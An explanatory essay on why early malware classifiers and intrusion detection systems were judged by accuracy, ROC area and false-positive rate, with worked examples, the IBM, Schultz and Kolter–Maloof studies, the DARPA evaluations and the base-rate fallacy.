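# Why malware classifiers were judged by accuracy, ROC area and false-positive rate, and what those measures left out

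## What accuracy, ROC area and false-positive rate measure

A malware classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell malicious software, such as viruses, spyware and ransomware, from benign software. Researchers have published such classifiers since the mid-1990s and have mostly compared them by running each one on a fixed collection of malicious and benign files and counting its mistakes. Nobody alters the files during the test to evade detection. Researchers then use the counts to calculate a few standard measures. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, found that most of the work they reviewed had used only accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, though numerous papers also stress a low false-positive rate.

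### Signatures, features and test sets

Antivirus products have long relied on signatures. An analyst takes apart known malware and writes down a pattern that identifies it, and the scanner flags any file that matches the pattern. The weakness is that somebody has to find the malware first. Raff and Nicholas add that writing signatures takes analysts a lot of work, and they cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of the applications were unique to one machine. A widely installed detector therefore regularly scans files that no analyst has examined.

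A learned detector works from features, which are measurable properties of a file. Static features come from the file on disk, such as its byte sequences or the system functions it imports. Dynamic features come from running the file, usually in a virtual machine, and recording what it does, such as creating files or editing registry entries. A learning algorithm takes the features and labels of many files and produces a rule that turns a new file's features into a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the detector flags the file as malicious.

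Raghavan, Di Troia and Stamp (2023) give a typical case in *Hidden Markov Models with Random Restarts vs Boosting for Malware Detection*. They converted each program into its sequence of opcodes (the names of the processor instructions), kept the 30 most common opcodes of each malware family and grouped the rest as "other". They then trained a statistical model of each family's sequences. A new file's score is the log-likelihood of its sequence under that model, divided by the sequence's length so that long and short programs are comparable.

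A detector learns from files called the training set. It may have memorised those files, so researchers measure its errors on a separate test set. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, describe this routine as the accepted one in machine learning and say that the computer security community borrowed it. It usually includes cross-validation, which makes fuller use of a small collection. In the 5-fold version, which Raghavan and colleagues used, the researcher cuts the collection into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation*, used ten parts to compare learning algorithms on medical data, because a single split of a limited data set gives an unreliable estimate of the true error rate.

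The separation between training and test files is easy to break. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that a researcher who picks the threshold by looking at the test results can easily produce over-optimistic figures. Researchers can avoid this by making such choices on a third set of files, the validation set.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

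Suppose a detector gives the invented scores below to a test set of five malicious and five benign files. Each row also shows the result of setting the threshold just under that file's score, so that the detector flags that file and every file above it.

| Score | True class | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | malicious | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.90 | malicious | 40% | 0% | 70% |
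| 0.80 | benign | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.70 | malicious | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| 0.60 | malicious | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.40 | benign | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.30 | malicious | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.20 | benign | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.10 | benign | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.05 | benign | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Take a threshold of 0.65. The detector flags four files. Three of them are malicious (true positives, TP) and one is benign (a false positive, FP). Of the six files it lets through, four are benign (true negatives, TN) and two are malicious (false negatives, FN). The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

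$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} = \frac{7}{10}$$

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{3}{5} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{1}{5}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{3}{4}$$

Accuracy is the share of all files that a classifier labels correctly. The detection rate, which papers also call the true-positive rate, recall or sensitivity, is the share of malicious files that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious.

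### The ROC curve and its area

All four ratios depend on the threshold. A ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) shows how two of them change as the threshold moves. The false-positive rate is on the horizontal axis and the detection rate is on the vertical axis.

For the ten files, the curve begins at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above 0.95 and the detector flags nothing. As the threshold drops past each file, a malicious file moves the curve up by one fifth and a benign file moves it right by one fifth. The malicious files at 0.95 and 0.90 raise it to 40%, and the benign file at 0.80 moves it one step right. The malicious files at 0.70 and 0.60 raise it to 80%, the benign file at 0.40 moves it right again, and the malicious file at 0.30 raises it to 100%. The last three benign files move it along the top edge to the right-hand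 corner.

The area under this staircase is a row of five columns, one for each benign file, each one fifth wide. Their heights are 2/5, 4/5, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\left(\tfrac{2}{5}+\tfrac{4}{5}+1+1+1\right) = \tfrac{21}{25} = 0.84$$

The same number can be found by counting pairs, without a curve. Pairing every malicious file with every benign file gives 25 pairs, and the number is the fraction of pairs in which the malicious file has the higher score. The malicious files at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all five benign files. Those at 0.70 and 0.60 each score higher than four, all but the benign file at 0.80. The one at 0.30 scores higher than three. The total is 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 of the 25 pairs, or 0.84.

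The two calculations must give the same result because, when the curve steps right at a benign file, its height is the share of malicious files that scored above that file. The column under each step therefore counts the pairs in which that benign file scored lower, and the whole area is the share of all pairs in which the malicious file scored higher. So the ROC area, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A detector that scores files at random gets about 0.5, and one that scores every malicious file above every benign file gets 1.

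In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained ROC area to radiologists by comparing pairs of cases, one abnormal and one normal. A pair scores 1 if the abnormal case ranks higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the average over all pairs equals the area under the curve when straight lines join its points. Their example used 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, that one reader had rated on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The scores for the 2,958 pairs added up to about 2,642, which gives an area of 0.893. The equality holds however the scores are distributed in either group, which is useful for malware because nobody knows those distributions. Their formula for the standard error gave 0.032 for these scans, so with around a hundred test cases, a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 in ROC area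 may be luck.

### What each measure is good for

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to understand, but it treats the two kinds of mistake as equal. In the table, two thresholds reach 80% accuracy. The one just under 0.60 misses one malicious file and raises one false alarm, while the one just under 0.30 misses none and raises two false alarms. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these thresholds, though a hospital and a games company might well choose differently.

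Accuracy also moves with the mix of files. If $p$ is the share of malicious files in the test set,

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{detection rate} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{false-positive rate})$$

Add 45 benign files to the example, with scores that repeat the pattern of the first five, and keep the threshold at 0.65. The detection rate is still 3/5, the false-positive rate is 10/50, which is still 20%, and the malicious file wins 210 of 250 pairs, which is still 0.84. Accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, although the detector has not changed at all. A program that calls every file benign would now be 91% accurate. (Precision falls from 75% to 23%, which is why figures that look excellent in a test can mean mostly false alarms in use, where malware is rare.)

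Real collections can be just as lopsided toward malware. Raghavan and colleagues had 2,316 samples of a Trojan family named Zbot and 107 benign programs, so a classifier that flagged everything would be about 96% accurate on the whole set. In the trials they scored by accuracy, they tested on only 200 samples from each of their large families to bring the classes closer to balance.

The false-positive rate matters because, as Raff and Nicholas note, people who keep having to rescue legitimate programs from their antivirus software stop using it, and its accuracy is then irrelevant. The field has no agreed limit, but most papers that emphasise the issue achieve rates between 1% and 0.1%. Reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate in that range comes closest to how a vendor has to set a threshold. This requires a large benign test set, because a single false alarm among 107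 benign programs already gives a rate of 0.9%.

ROC area is suited to comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold. Bradley recommended it over accuracy as a single number for comparing learning algorithms because it does not depend on the threshold or the class proportions, and because it separated the algorithms more sharply in his experiments. On images of cervical cells, a perceptron (a single artificial neuron) and a decision-tree method both reached 85.0% accuracy, but their ROC areas were 0.978 and about 0.88. The perceptron ranked the cells much better, which its accuracy at the default threshold did not show. ROC area also directly fits a job that Raff and Nicholas describe, in which an analyst has a backlog of suspicious files and wants to work through the malware first.

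The area averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In the ten-file example, the three right-hand columns contribute 0.60 of the 0.84, and they all lie at false-positive rates above 40%. Two detectors can also have the same area but differ at the low false-positive rates that matter in practice. Suppose a second detector ranks one malicious file first, then a benign one, then the other four malicious files, then the remaining benign ones. It also ranks the malicious file higher in 21 of the 25 pairs. With no false alarms allowed, it catches one malicious file, while the first detector catches two. With one false alarm allowed, it catches all five, while the first catches four. Bradley accordingly advised that, for one particular application, it is better to fix the required detection rate and minimise false positives, or to fix the false-positive rate and maximise detection.

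### The assumption of a fixed source

Every measure above is an average. Accuracy averages a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one over all test files. The detection rate does so over the malicious files, the false-positive rate averages false alarms over the benign ones, and ROC area averages the pair scores. Decision theory has a general form for this. In the notation of Cárdenas and Baras, $C$ is the true class of an item (1 for malicious, 0 for benign), $A$ is the detector's output (1 for an alarm) and $L(C,A)$ is the cost of that combination. The quantity of interest is the expected cost, $E[L(C,A)]$. If right answers cost nothing, it works out as

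$$E[L(C,A)] = p\,(1-\text{detection rate})\,L(1,0) + (1-p)\,(\text{false-positive rate})\,L(0,1)$$

where $L(1,0)$ is the cost of a miss and $L(0,1)$ that of a false alarm. Set both to 1 and the result is the probability of error, which is 1 minus accuracy. At the threshold of 0.65 in the example it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

An expected loss depends on a probability distribution, which here means a source that produces files with certain frequencies. A test estimates the expected loss by treating the test files as independent draws from that source. More files make the estimate better and cross-validation makes it steadier, but only for the source of the collection. Hanley and McNeil's standard error has the same limit, since it measures chance variation between samples of the same kind of case. The test figure predicts performance in use only if later files come from the same source.

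Representative samples of malware are hard to obtain. Raff and Nicholas observe that nobody can sample at random from the programs that may exist, or measure how much of that range a collection covers. Arp and colleagues likewise say that security researchers rarely know the true distribution exactly and have to hope that a fixed set of samples resembles it.

ROC area, detection rate and false-positive rate hold steady when the proportion of malicious to benign files changes, provided the files within each class stay alike. They can shift when the files themselves change. In the ten-file example, if two new malicious files scoring 0.30 replace the two that scored 0.95 and 0.90, the detection rate at a threshold of 0.65 drops from 60% to 20%, and the ROC area from 0.84 to 0.68. The class mix is still five to five and the false-positive rate is still 20%. Ordinary turnover in software can cause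 such a shift, and so can an attacker who reworks malware until its score is low. Because of such attackers, Cárdenas and Baras wanted security classifiers judged by their performance under the worst feasible attack instead of their average performance.

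## 1995–2006: how the first learned detectors came to be scored this way

The researchers who built the first learned malware detectors, starting at IBM in the mid-1990s, knew that virus writers might adapt to them. They still measured their detectors on files that nobody had altered in response.

### IBM's boot-sector network

IBM's antivirus laboratory wanted a program that would recognise a virus before anyone had analysed it. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues (1995), in *Biologically inspired defenses against computer viruses*, put the number of new viruses at more than three a day and thought that human analysts were only just keeping pace. Even after a signature was ready, it could take several months for a substantial fraction of customers to receive the update, according to IBM's patent *Method and apparatus for detecting a presence of a computer virus*, filed in 1996.

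Learned detection began with boot-sector viruses, which infect the block of code, typically 512 bytes, that a PC loads when it starts. Tesauro, Kephart and Sorkin (1996), in *Neural networks for computer virus recognition*, explain that these made up about 5% of known viruses but caused nearly 90% of incidents. Training a detector was difficult because so few samples existed.

The patent describes a way around this. The researcher randomly divides known viral and clean boot sectors into a training set and a test set. A program lists the three-byte sequences in the training viruses and removes any that also occur in the clean training sectors. Tens of thousands of sequences can remain, so the program keeps a few dozen, chosen so that every training virus contains at least four of them. A neural network then learns how much weight to give the number of times each sequence occurs in a boot sector.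 *The Hot Zone*, an article about the laboratory, compares the weights to demerits that send a boot sector into quarantine once it collects enough of them.

None of the clean training sectors contains any of the chosen sequences, so a network could get a perfect training score by flagging any sector that contained even one. Such a network would probably raise many false alarms on new clean sectors. One remedy in the patent is to add an artificial clean example for each sequence, containing that sequence once and none of the others, so that the network learns that one match is not enough. IBM's researchers were therefore trying to limit false positives during training, before they measured the network's performance.

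According to the patent, a general judgement that a program looks viral is less certain than a match with a known signature, but it can still be very useful if it hardly ever flags a clean program. Tesauro, Kephart and Sorkin list the balance between false positives and false negatives among the problems they had to solve to turn the network into a product, and they set that balance according to what users expected. IBM distributed the network to millions of PC users as part of IBM AntiVirus.

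IBM's work is usually credited with detecting 80–85% of unknown boot-sector viruses, with under 1% false positives. Those rates appear in a later paper, *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (Schultz, Eskin and colleagues, 2001), which adds that IBM's attempt to extend the technique to Windows programs did not reach comparable accuracy.

### The comparison by Schultz and colleagues

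Schultz and colleagues, at Columbia University and Stony Brook, wanted a detector that would work on Windows and MS-DOS programs in general. They collected 4,266 programs, 3,265 malicious and 1,001 clean. The malicious ones came from public FTP sites; 95% were viruses and 5% were Trojans. Most of the clean ones came from a fresh installation of Windows 98 with Microsoft Office 97, and the rest were small downloads.

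The labels came from an updated McAfee scanner, so the error rates measure agreement with McAfee. If the scanner missed a malicious program, a learned detector that caught it would be counted as making a false positive. Using these labels also meant that no commercial scanner could serve as the baseline, because the products already had signatures for all the malicious files. Schultz and colleagues therefore wrote their own signature generator. For each malicious training file, it joined byte sequences that occurred only in malicious files into a signature.

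They tried three learned approaches. The first was RIPPER, an algorithm that learns short if-then rules. Its rules were based on which system libraries a program uses, which functions it calls in them, or how many different functions it calls in each. One rule classified any program that calls a function in a Visual Basic library as malicious. The tool that extracted these features could read only 244 of the programs, 38 malicious and 206 clean.

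The second approach was naive Bayes applied to the readable strings inside each file. For a program with strings $F_1,\dots,F_n$ it computes a score for each class $C$, malicious or benign,

$$P(C)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(F_i\mid C)$$

and picks the class with the higher score. $P(C)$ is the share of that class in the collection, and the other factors come from how often each string turned up in each class during training. The method is "naive" because it multiplies these factors as if the strings occurred independently of each other.

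In the sample values that Schultz and colleagues print, the string "windows" has 45/47 for benign and 2/47 for malicious, and `*.COM` has 1/12 for benign and 11/12 for malicious. No benign program contained `*.COM`, but its benign value was kept above zero because a zero would have cancelled all other evidence that a file was benign. For a hypothetical program containing only these two strings, the products are 45/564 for benign and 22/564 for malicious, so the strings alone favour benign by about two to one. But 77% of the collection was malicious, and multiplying by $P(C)$ gives about 0.019 for benign and 0.030 for malicious, so the program is flagged because of the mix of files the researchers happened to collect.

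The third approach, multi-naive Bayes, applied the same idea to the bytes of the whole file. The table of byte sequences was too big for a machine with one gigabyte of memory, so the researchers split the data among six naive Bayes classifiers and multiplied their outputs.

Five-fold cross-validation gave these results:

| Method | Programs | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
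| Signatures | 4,266 | 33.75% | 0% | 49.28% |
| RIPPER, libraries used | 244 | 57.89% | 9.22% | 83.62% |
| RIPPER, functions called | 244 | 71.05% | 7.77% | 89.36% |
| RIPPER, functions counted per library | 244 | 52.63% | 5.34% | 89.07% |
| Naive Bayes, strings | 4,266 | 97.43% | 3.80% | 97.11% |
| Multi-naive Bayes, bytes | 4,266 | 97.76% | 6.01% | 96.88% |

(Some of the printed rates differ a little from the raw counts. Naive Bayes raised 41 false alarms on 1,001 clean programs, which is 4.10%. The authors averaged five test rounds, which may explain it.)

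The accuracy column is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the programs were malicious. A detector that called everything malicious would be 76.5% accurate on the full collection, far above the signature method, which raised no false alarms. On the 244 programs that RIPPER could use, a detector that called everything clean would be 84.4% accurate, slightly better than RIPPER was with its list of libraries.

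Which method came out best also depended on the measure. Schultz and colleagues emphasized multi-naive Bayes, which had the highest detection rate, but naive Bayes on strings had higher accuracy and fewer false positives. Maloof (2011), in *System and method for detecting malicious executable code*, a patent on a later detector, notes that the ROC curve for naive Bayes on strings also appears to lie above the curve for multi-naive Bayes over most of the range, and concludes that naive Bayes on strings was probably the best method. He also objects that each kind of feature was tested with only one learning algorithm, and that RIPPER was trained on far fewer programs. RIPPER's poor results could therefore be due to the features, the algorithm or the small sample.

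### What "new" meant

The paper's title refers to detecting new malicious executables. In the experiment, a file counted as new if it was outside the four-fifths of the collection used to train the detector. McAfee's scanner recognised all the malicious files, so someone had already analysed them. The authors don't mention sorting the files by date, so a detector could have trained on one year's viruses and been tested on an older one. They removed duplicates, but one of two closely related files could still end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

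This is a fair test of whether a detector has learned something more general than a list of known files. The signature method caught 100% of the malicious files it had already seen but only 33.75% of those it had not. The test does not show whether a detector will catch next month's viruses. Schultz and colleagues note, in describing RIPPER, that this kind of learning assumes that unseen data resemble the training data.

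The paper's conclusion nonetheless applies the results on held-out files to future ones. Virus writers were producing 8 to 10 malicious programs a day, and vendors updated their scanners about once a month, so 240 to 300 new programs would appear between updates. The paper estimates that its method would catch 216 to 270 of these and signatures 87 to 109, which are rates of 90% and 36%, neither of which is in the table. The estimate holds only if next month's viruses are like those already on the FTP sites, and cross-validation cannot check this.

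### Evasion argued but not tested

The paper has a short section called "Defeating Detection Models", which considers what a virus writer could do if the detection model were compromised. It goes through the methods one at a time:

- Removing the signatures from a malicious program would be possible but difficult.
- To get past RIPPER's rules, an author would have to change which system resources the program appears to use.
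- Naive Bayes would require changes to a significant number of features. Encryption could achieve this, at some cost in overhead for a small program. As a safeguard, the detector calls a file malicious if it contains no string seen in training.
- Multi-naive Bayes is in the authors' view the most secure, because an attacker would have to alter every line of machine code that the model had learned, which would be slow and would change what the program does.

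Schultz and colleagues did not test any of this by altering files, so their paper reports no evasion rate for any of its methods. The claim about multi-naive Bayes is also stronger than the classifier's formula supports. Naive Bayes combines all the evidence from a program, so its classification can change once enough of that evidence changes. An experiment would be needed to find how much of the program must be altered, and it could be far less than every line.

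They also consider attackers who get hold of malicious programs that the detector missed and copy them. They think this would help the detector, because retraining on a larger set of similar misses would make it more accurate. But somebody has to find and label the missed programs before retraining can begin, and the detector was supposed to protect people during that delay.

The paper in effect ranks strings and bytes twice, by error rate and by security. Their error rates are almost level, with strings slightly ahead on accuracy. The authors consider bytes clearly more secure, and describe strings as "not very robust" because they are easy to change. They measured the error rates over thousands of files but only argued for the security ranking. Later researchers could compare their own error rates with the table, but they had no figures for resistance to attack to improve on.

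### Kolter and Maloof's ROC areas

The next major study, Kolter and Maloof's *Learning to detect malicious executables in the wild* (2004), made ROC area its main result. Kolter and Maloof gathered 1,971 benign and 1,651 malicious Windows programs. "In the wild" meant they left the programs as they found them, including any obfuscation (disguise of the code) that the malware's authors had applied.

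Kolter and Maloof used byte n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent bytes, as features. A program slides along the file one byte at a time and records each run, so neighbouring n-grams overlap. In a later investigation of byte n-grams, Edward Raff and colleagues point out that this is convenient because it requires no knowledge of viruses. They also credit IBM's three-byte sequences as one of the earliest uses of the idea. Kolter and Maloof's collection produced more than 255 million distinct n-grams, so they had to select the most relevant ones.

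Maloof's patent names information gain as a way to make the selection. If $v$ is 1 when a file contains the n-gram and 0 when it does not, the information gain is

$$\sum_{v\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_{C} P(v,C)\,\log\frac{P(v,C)}{P(v)\,P(C)}$$

where $P(v,C)$ is the share of files that have that value of $v$ and belong to class $C$. An n-gram that is equally common in malicious and benign files has a gain of zero, since finding it reveals nothing about the class. The gain is high when the n-gram is common in one class and rare in the other. Each program then becomes a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each selected n-gram.

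Kolter and Maloof trained eight kinds of classifier on this one collection, which avoided the mismatch in the 2001 comparison. Boosted decision trees did best, with an ROC area of 0.996. A decision tree classifies a file by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features. Boosting trains a succession of trees, each concentrating on the files that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their outputs by vote.

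By the pair-counting rule, an area of 0.996 means that the malicious file ranked higher in 99.6% of malicious-benign pairs. About 13,000 of the collection's roughly 3.25 million pairs were therefore in the wrong order. At the extreme, a detector that caught no malware until its false-positive rate reached 0.4%, and all of it from there on, would have the same area. Nothing suggests that boosted trees behaved like this, but the area alone cannot rule it out.

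The journal version, Kolter and Maloof's *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild* (2006), added a test of their detectors on 291 malicious programs discovered after they had gathered the original collection. The abstract reports that boosted decision trees detected 0.98 of them, or about 285, for a desired false-positive rate of 0.05. Because the programs were discovered later, this test provides evidence about future malware that cross-validation cannot, and better evidence than anything in the 2001 table.

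The follow-up set contained only malicious programs, so it could measure detection but could not show whether the false-positive rate stayed at 5% on newer benign software. Even 5% is high, since it would mean about 99 false alarms on the original 1,971 benign programs. The people who wrote the 291 programs also had no particular reason to try to evade this detector, so the test covers the ordinary passage of time but not attackers who adapt.

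### The reasons researchers gave

Schultz and colleagues justify cross-validation in one sentence, calling it the standard data mining method for estimating performance on unseen data. They do not argue that it suits malware in particular. This fits Cárdenas and Baras's account of security researchers borrowing a routine from machine learning.

The use of ROC analysis was better justified. Maloof explains in his patent that he and his colleague evaluated their methods this way because the two kinds of error in this field are not equally serious, and how serious each one is isn't known. Their performance metric was the area under the ROC curve.

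Which detector is best in the 2001 results depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, so a researcher who doesn't know that can't choose one for everyone. Multi-naive Bayes missed 74 malicious programs and raised 61 false alarms, while naive Bayes on strings missed 89 and raised 41. Choosing multi-naive Bayes therefore avoids 15 misses but adds 20 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 1⅓ times as much harm as a false alarm. Replacing signatures with naive Bayes on strings avoids 2,074 misses but adds 41 false alarms. On this collection, that is worthwhile unless a false alarm does more harm than about 50 misses, though this threshold would be much lower where clean files greatly outnumber malicious ones.

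A ROC curve lets the user choose how many false positives to accept for a higher detection rate. Schultz and colleagues used theirs to suggest a detection rate of 98.79% with 8.87% false positives for a high-security setting, and 65.62% with 0.39% for a mail server. Kolter and Maloof's software lets a user pick a point on a curve and produces a classifier that operates at that point.

This is a good argument for publishing the curve, but a weaker one for ranking detectors by the area under it, because the area also counts thresholds that no user would choose. IBM's researchers had a product to ship, so they could be more definite about the balance they wanted between detection and false positives.

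### Reasons that can be inferred

The remaining explanations are inferences from the circumstances. One is that signature scanners had already set the standard for judging detectors. Schultz and colleagues write that vendors designed signatures for a false-positive rate as close to zero as possible. In the section *Performance on Known Executables* of a companion paper, Schultz (2001) tested both kinds of detector on files they had already seen. Signatures caught 100% of the malware with no false alarms, and the learned method caught 99.87% with a false-positive rate of 2%. A learned detector could outperform signatures only on unseen files, and even there a sceptical reader would want to know how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

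The researchers' practice of testing on fixed collections would have been familiar to antivirus reviewers as well as data miners. In a January 1997 product comparison, the magazine Virus Bulletin (1997) ran scanners against a fixed set of 86 boot-sector viruses, each on its own diskette, and counted false positives on a collection of clean files.

Fixed collections also make it possible, in principle, to compare detectors, though in these studies the comparisons were sound only within each paper. Schultz and colleagues could not compare their detector with the industry's hand-written heuristics, partly because no comparable data set existed, and they put their own collection on the web. Kolter and Maloof still gathered their own, so nobody can say how their ROC area of 0.996 relates to the 97.11% accuracy that Schultz and colleagues reported in 2001.

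Intrusion detection, the search for signs of attack in network traffic and system records, probably had some influence too. Schultz and colleagues adapted a data-mining framework that one of them, Stolfo, had helped build for intrusion detection. The DARPA evaluations, run by the US defence research agency, tested intrusion detection systems.

The last likely reason is that researchers had no standard attack to test against. Calculating a ROC area takes only a list of scores and labels, but for an evasion test the researcher has to decide what the attacker knows and what changes to allow, and then check that each altered program still works. Laboratories that made different choices would get figures they could not compare.

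The lack of an agreed procedure helps explain why there was no standard test on altered files. It explains less well why there was no test at all, since researchers could have tried a few dozen altered files without one. Evasion was already a known possibility. IBM's patent also describes using its method to identify which compiler produced a program, and there the inventors remark that someone hiding illegal activity, such as virus writing, might deliberately remove revealing text. When Maloof filed his own patent in 2005, he reported that researchers had defeated commercial scanners with simple obfuscation. He also doubted the features used in the 2001 study, because a program built with a different compiler might look different enough to escape detection.

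### Evidence beyond the error rates

These detectors were also judged on things other than accuracy, ROC area and false-positive rate. IBM's network had to meet strict limits on memory and running time before it went to millions of customers. Virus Bulletin used its clean files to test speed as well as false positives. Kolter and Maloof asked whether their method could identify what a malicious program does, such as opening a backdoor or sending mass mail. The ROC areas there were lower, around 0.9, which they attributed to fewer training examples and the difficulty of getting correct labels. They described their system as a fielded application, meaning one in actual use, and their 2004 paper won the conference's award for best application paper.

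Schultz and colleagues were building their detector into a mail filter, and they planned to run it on a network of computers to measure its speed and accuracy in real conditions. They described their results as preliminary until they could test on a much larger collection. Still, when these researchers compared learned detectors by experiment, they ranked them by error rates, and none of the rates reported here came from malware altered to beat the detector under test.

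## 1998–2006: why a small false-positive rate still produced mostly false alarms

When Schultz and colleagues published their comparison in 2001, researchers in the related field of intrusion detection were already arguing about what false-positive rates mean in practice. Nearly all the traffic and records an intrusion detection system examines are harmless, as are nearly all the files a malware detector examines where malware is rare.

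### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a large comparison of intrusion detection systems for DARPA. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain that they could not record a working network because live attacks might damage it and the recording would contain private information that was too difficult to remove. Instead, they built a closed network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to remote machines.

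The team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Some were probes, which scan a network for weak points, or denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt a machine or service. The rest gave the attacker access to a machine or administrator rights on it. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, to tune their systems, and then two weeks without labels. They had to score each connection in the unlabelled traffic by how likely it was to be an attack.

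The Lincoln team drew ROC curves from these scores, but put false alarms per day on the horizontal axis instead of the usual false-positive rate. There were about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so ten false alarms a day corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.015%.

The best system detected roughly 75% of the 120 test attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. Most of its alarms were correct, partly because the simulated base was attacked twelve times a day, and the system detected about nine of those attacks. The data-mining system that Stolfo had helped build came second, detecting 64% with 20 false alarms a day. New kinds of attack were much harder to detect, and in two of the four attack categories even the best systems caught fewer than a quarter of them.

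The evaluators repeated the exercise in 1999, as Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (2000). At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught on average 72% of familiar, undisguised attacks and 19% of new ones. The evaluators had also redesigned some attacks to evade the network-based systems of 1998, though not the specific systems under test. This worked well against systems that read only network traffic, and the best system found just 3 of 11 stealthy port sweeps (scans for open services). Systems that read a machine's own audit records still caught the stealthy attempts to gain administrator rights on it.

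Lincoln Laboratory had modelled the exercise on DARPA's speech-recognition evaluations, in which many groups worked on the same data and progress was rapid. The format was just as attractive in security because anyone with a classification algorithm could test it without owning a network or staging an attack, and could compare the result with other people's. More than 90 sites downloaded at least part of the 1998 data. The 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest that drew 24 entrants, used a processed subset of it.

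### McHugh's criticism

John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University considered this the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation, but thought it had serious flaws. His paper *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) concentrated on false alarms, which come entirely from background traffic. The evaluators had published no evidence that a system would raise as many false alarms on their synthetic traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but innocent data, such as sudden floods of packets from badly written software, which can look exactly like an attack.

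The simulated base also carried very little traffic. On the four days that McHugh checked, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. More traffic means more false alarms per day, and he estimated that a network running at megabit speeds might produce 10 to 100 times as many, which would turn two a day into 20 to 200.

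This is why McHugh objected to putting false alarms per day on the axis of a ROC curve. Anyone could get whatever rate they liked by changing the timestamps on the same data. He traced the practice to word spotting, the search for chosen words in recorded speech, where a military customer had reasoned that a listener can handle only a limited number of alarms. He accepted that an operator's workload is worth measuring, but a reader needs to know the traffic volume to apply the figure anywhere else.

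A false-positive rate also depends on what is being counted, a problem McHugh called the unit of analysis. Suppose a system raises ten false alarms on 1,000 harmless sessions of 50 packets each. Its false-positive rate is 1% if it judges whole sessions and 0.02% if it judges single packets. DARPA had set its researchers a target of 0.1%, and McHugh wanted the agency to specify the unit. Malware researchers have a more natural unit, the file, but they still have to decide whether to count every file on a disk or only new ones.

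Lippmann and colleagues do not mention this critique in their report on the 1999 evaluation, but they concede part of it. They say their traffic was typical of the base they had measured but lighter than at some large sites, and that this kept the files small enough to download. They warn that the low false-alarm rates may be due to the light, unvarying traffic, and they plan to check the rates on a live network. They had also stopped scoring by session because participants had found it difficult to match alerts to connections, so an alert now needed only a time, a target and a score. McHugh thought this made matters worse, because there was no longer a total by which to divide the number of false alarms.

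His objections do much less damage to the finding that systems missed new attacks. He accepted that result, since it hardly depends on the background traffic, and complained only that the evaluators could have reached it with far less work. His objections are more serious for the false-alarm figures, which do depend on that traffic and formed one axis of every ROC curve. The KDD Cup data had the same problem because, as the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2007) pointed out, it came from the 1998 traffic.

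### The base-rate fallacy

Even a perfectly measured false-positive rate can mislead. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, argued that false alarms are what limits an intrusion detection system, contrary to earlier belief.

The person who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

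$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{P(\text{malicious})\,P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{alarm})}$$

The left-hand side is the precision. On the right, $P(\text{malicious})$ is the base rate $p$, and $P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{malicious})$ is the detection rate. Alarms come from malicious and benign items alike, so the denominator is the sum of the two contributions:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\times\text{detection rate}}{p\times\text{detection rate}+(1-p)\times\text{false-positive rate}}$$

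When $p$ is tiny, $1-p$ is almost 1, and the false-positive rate dominates the denominator unless it is tiny too.

Axelsson's journal paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and expect a figure near 99%.

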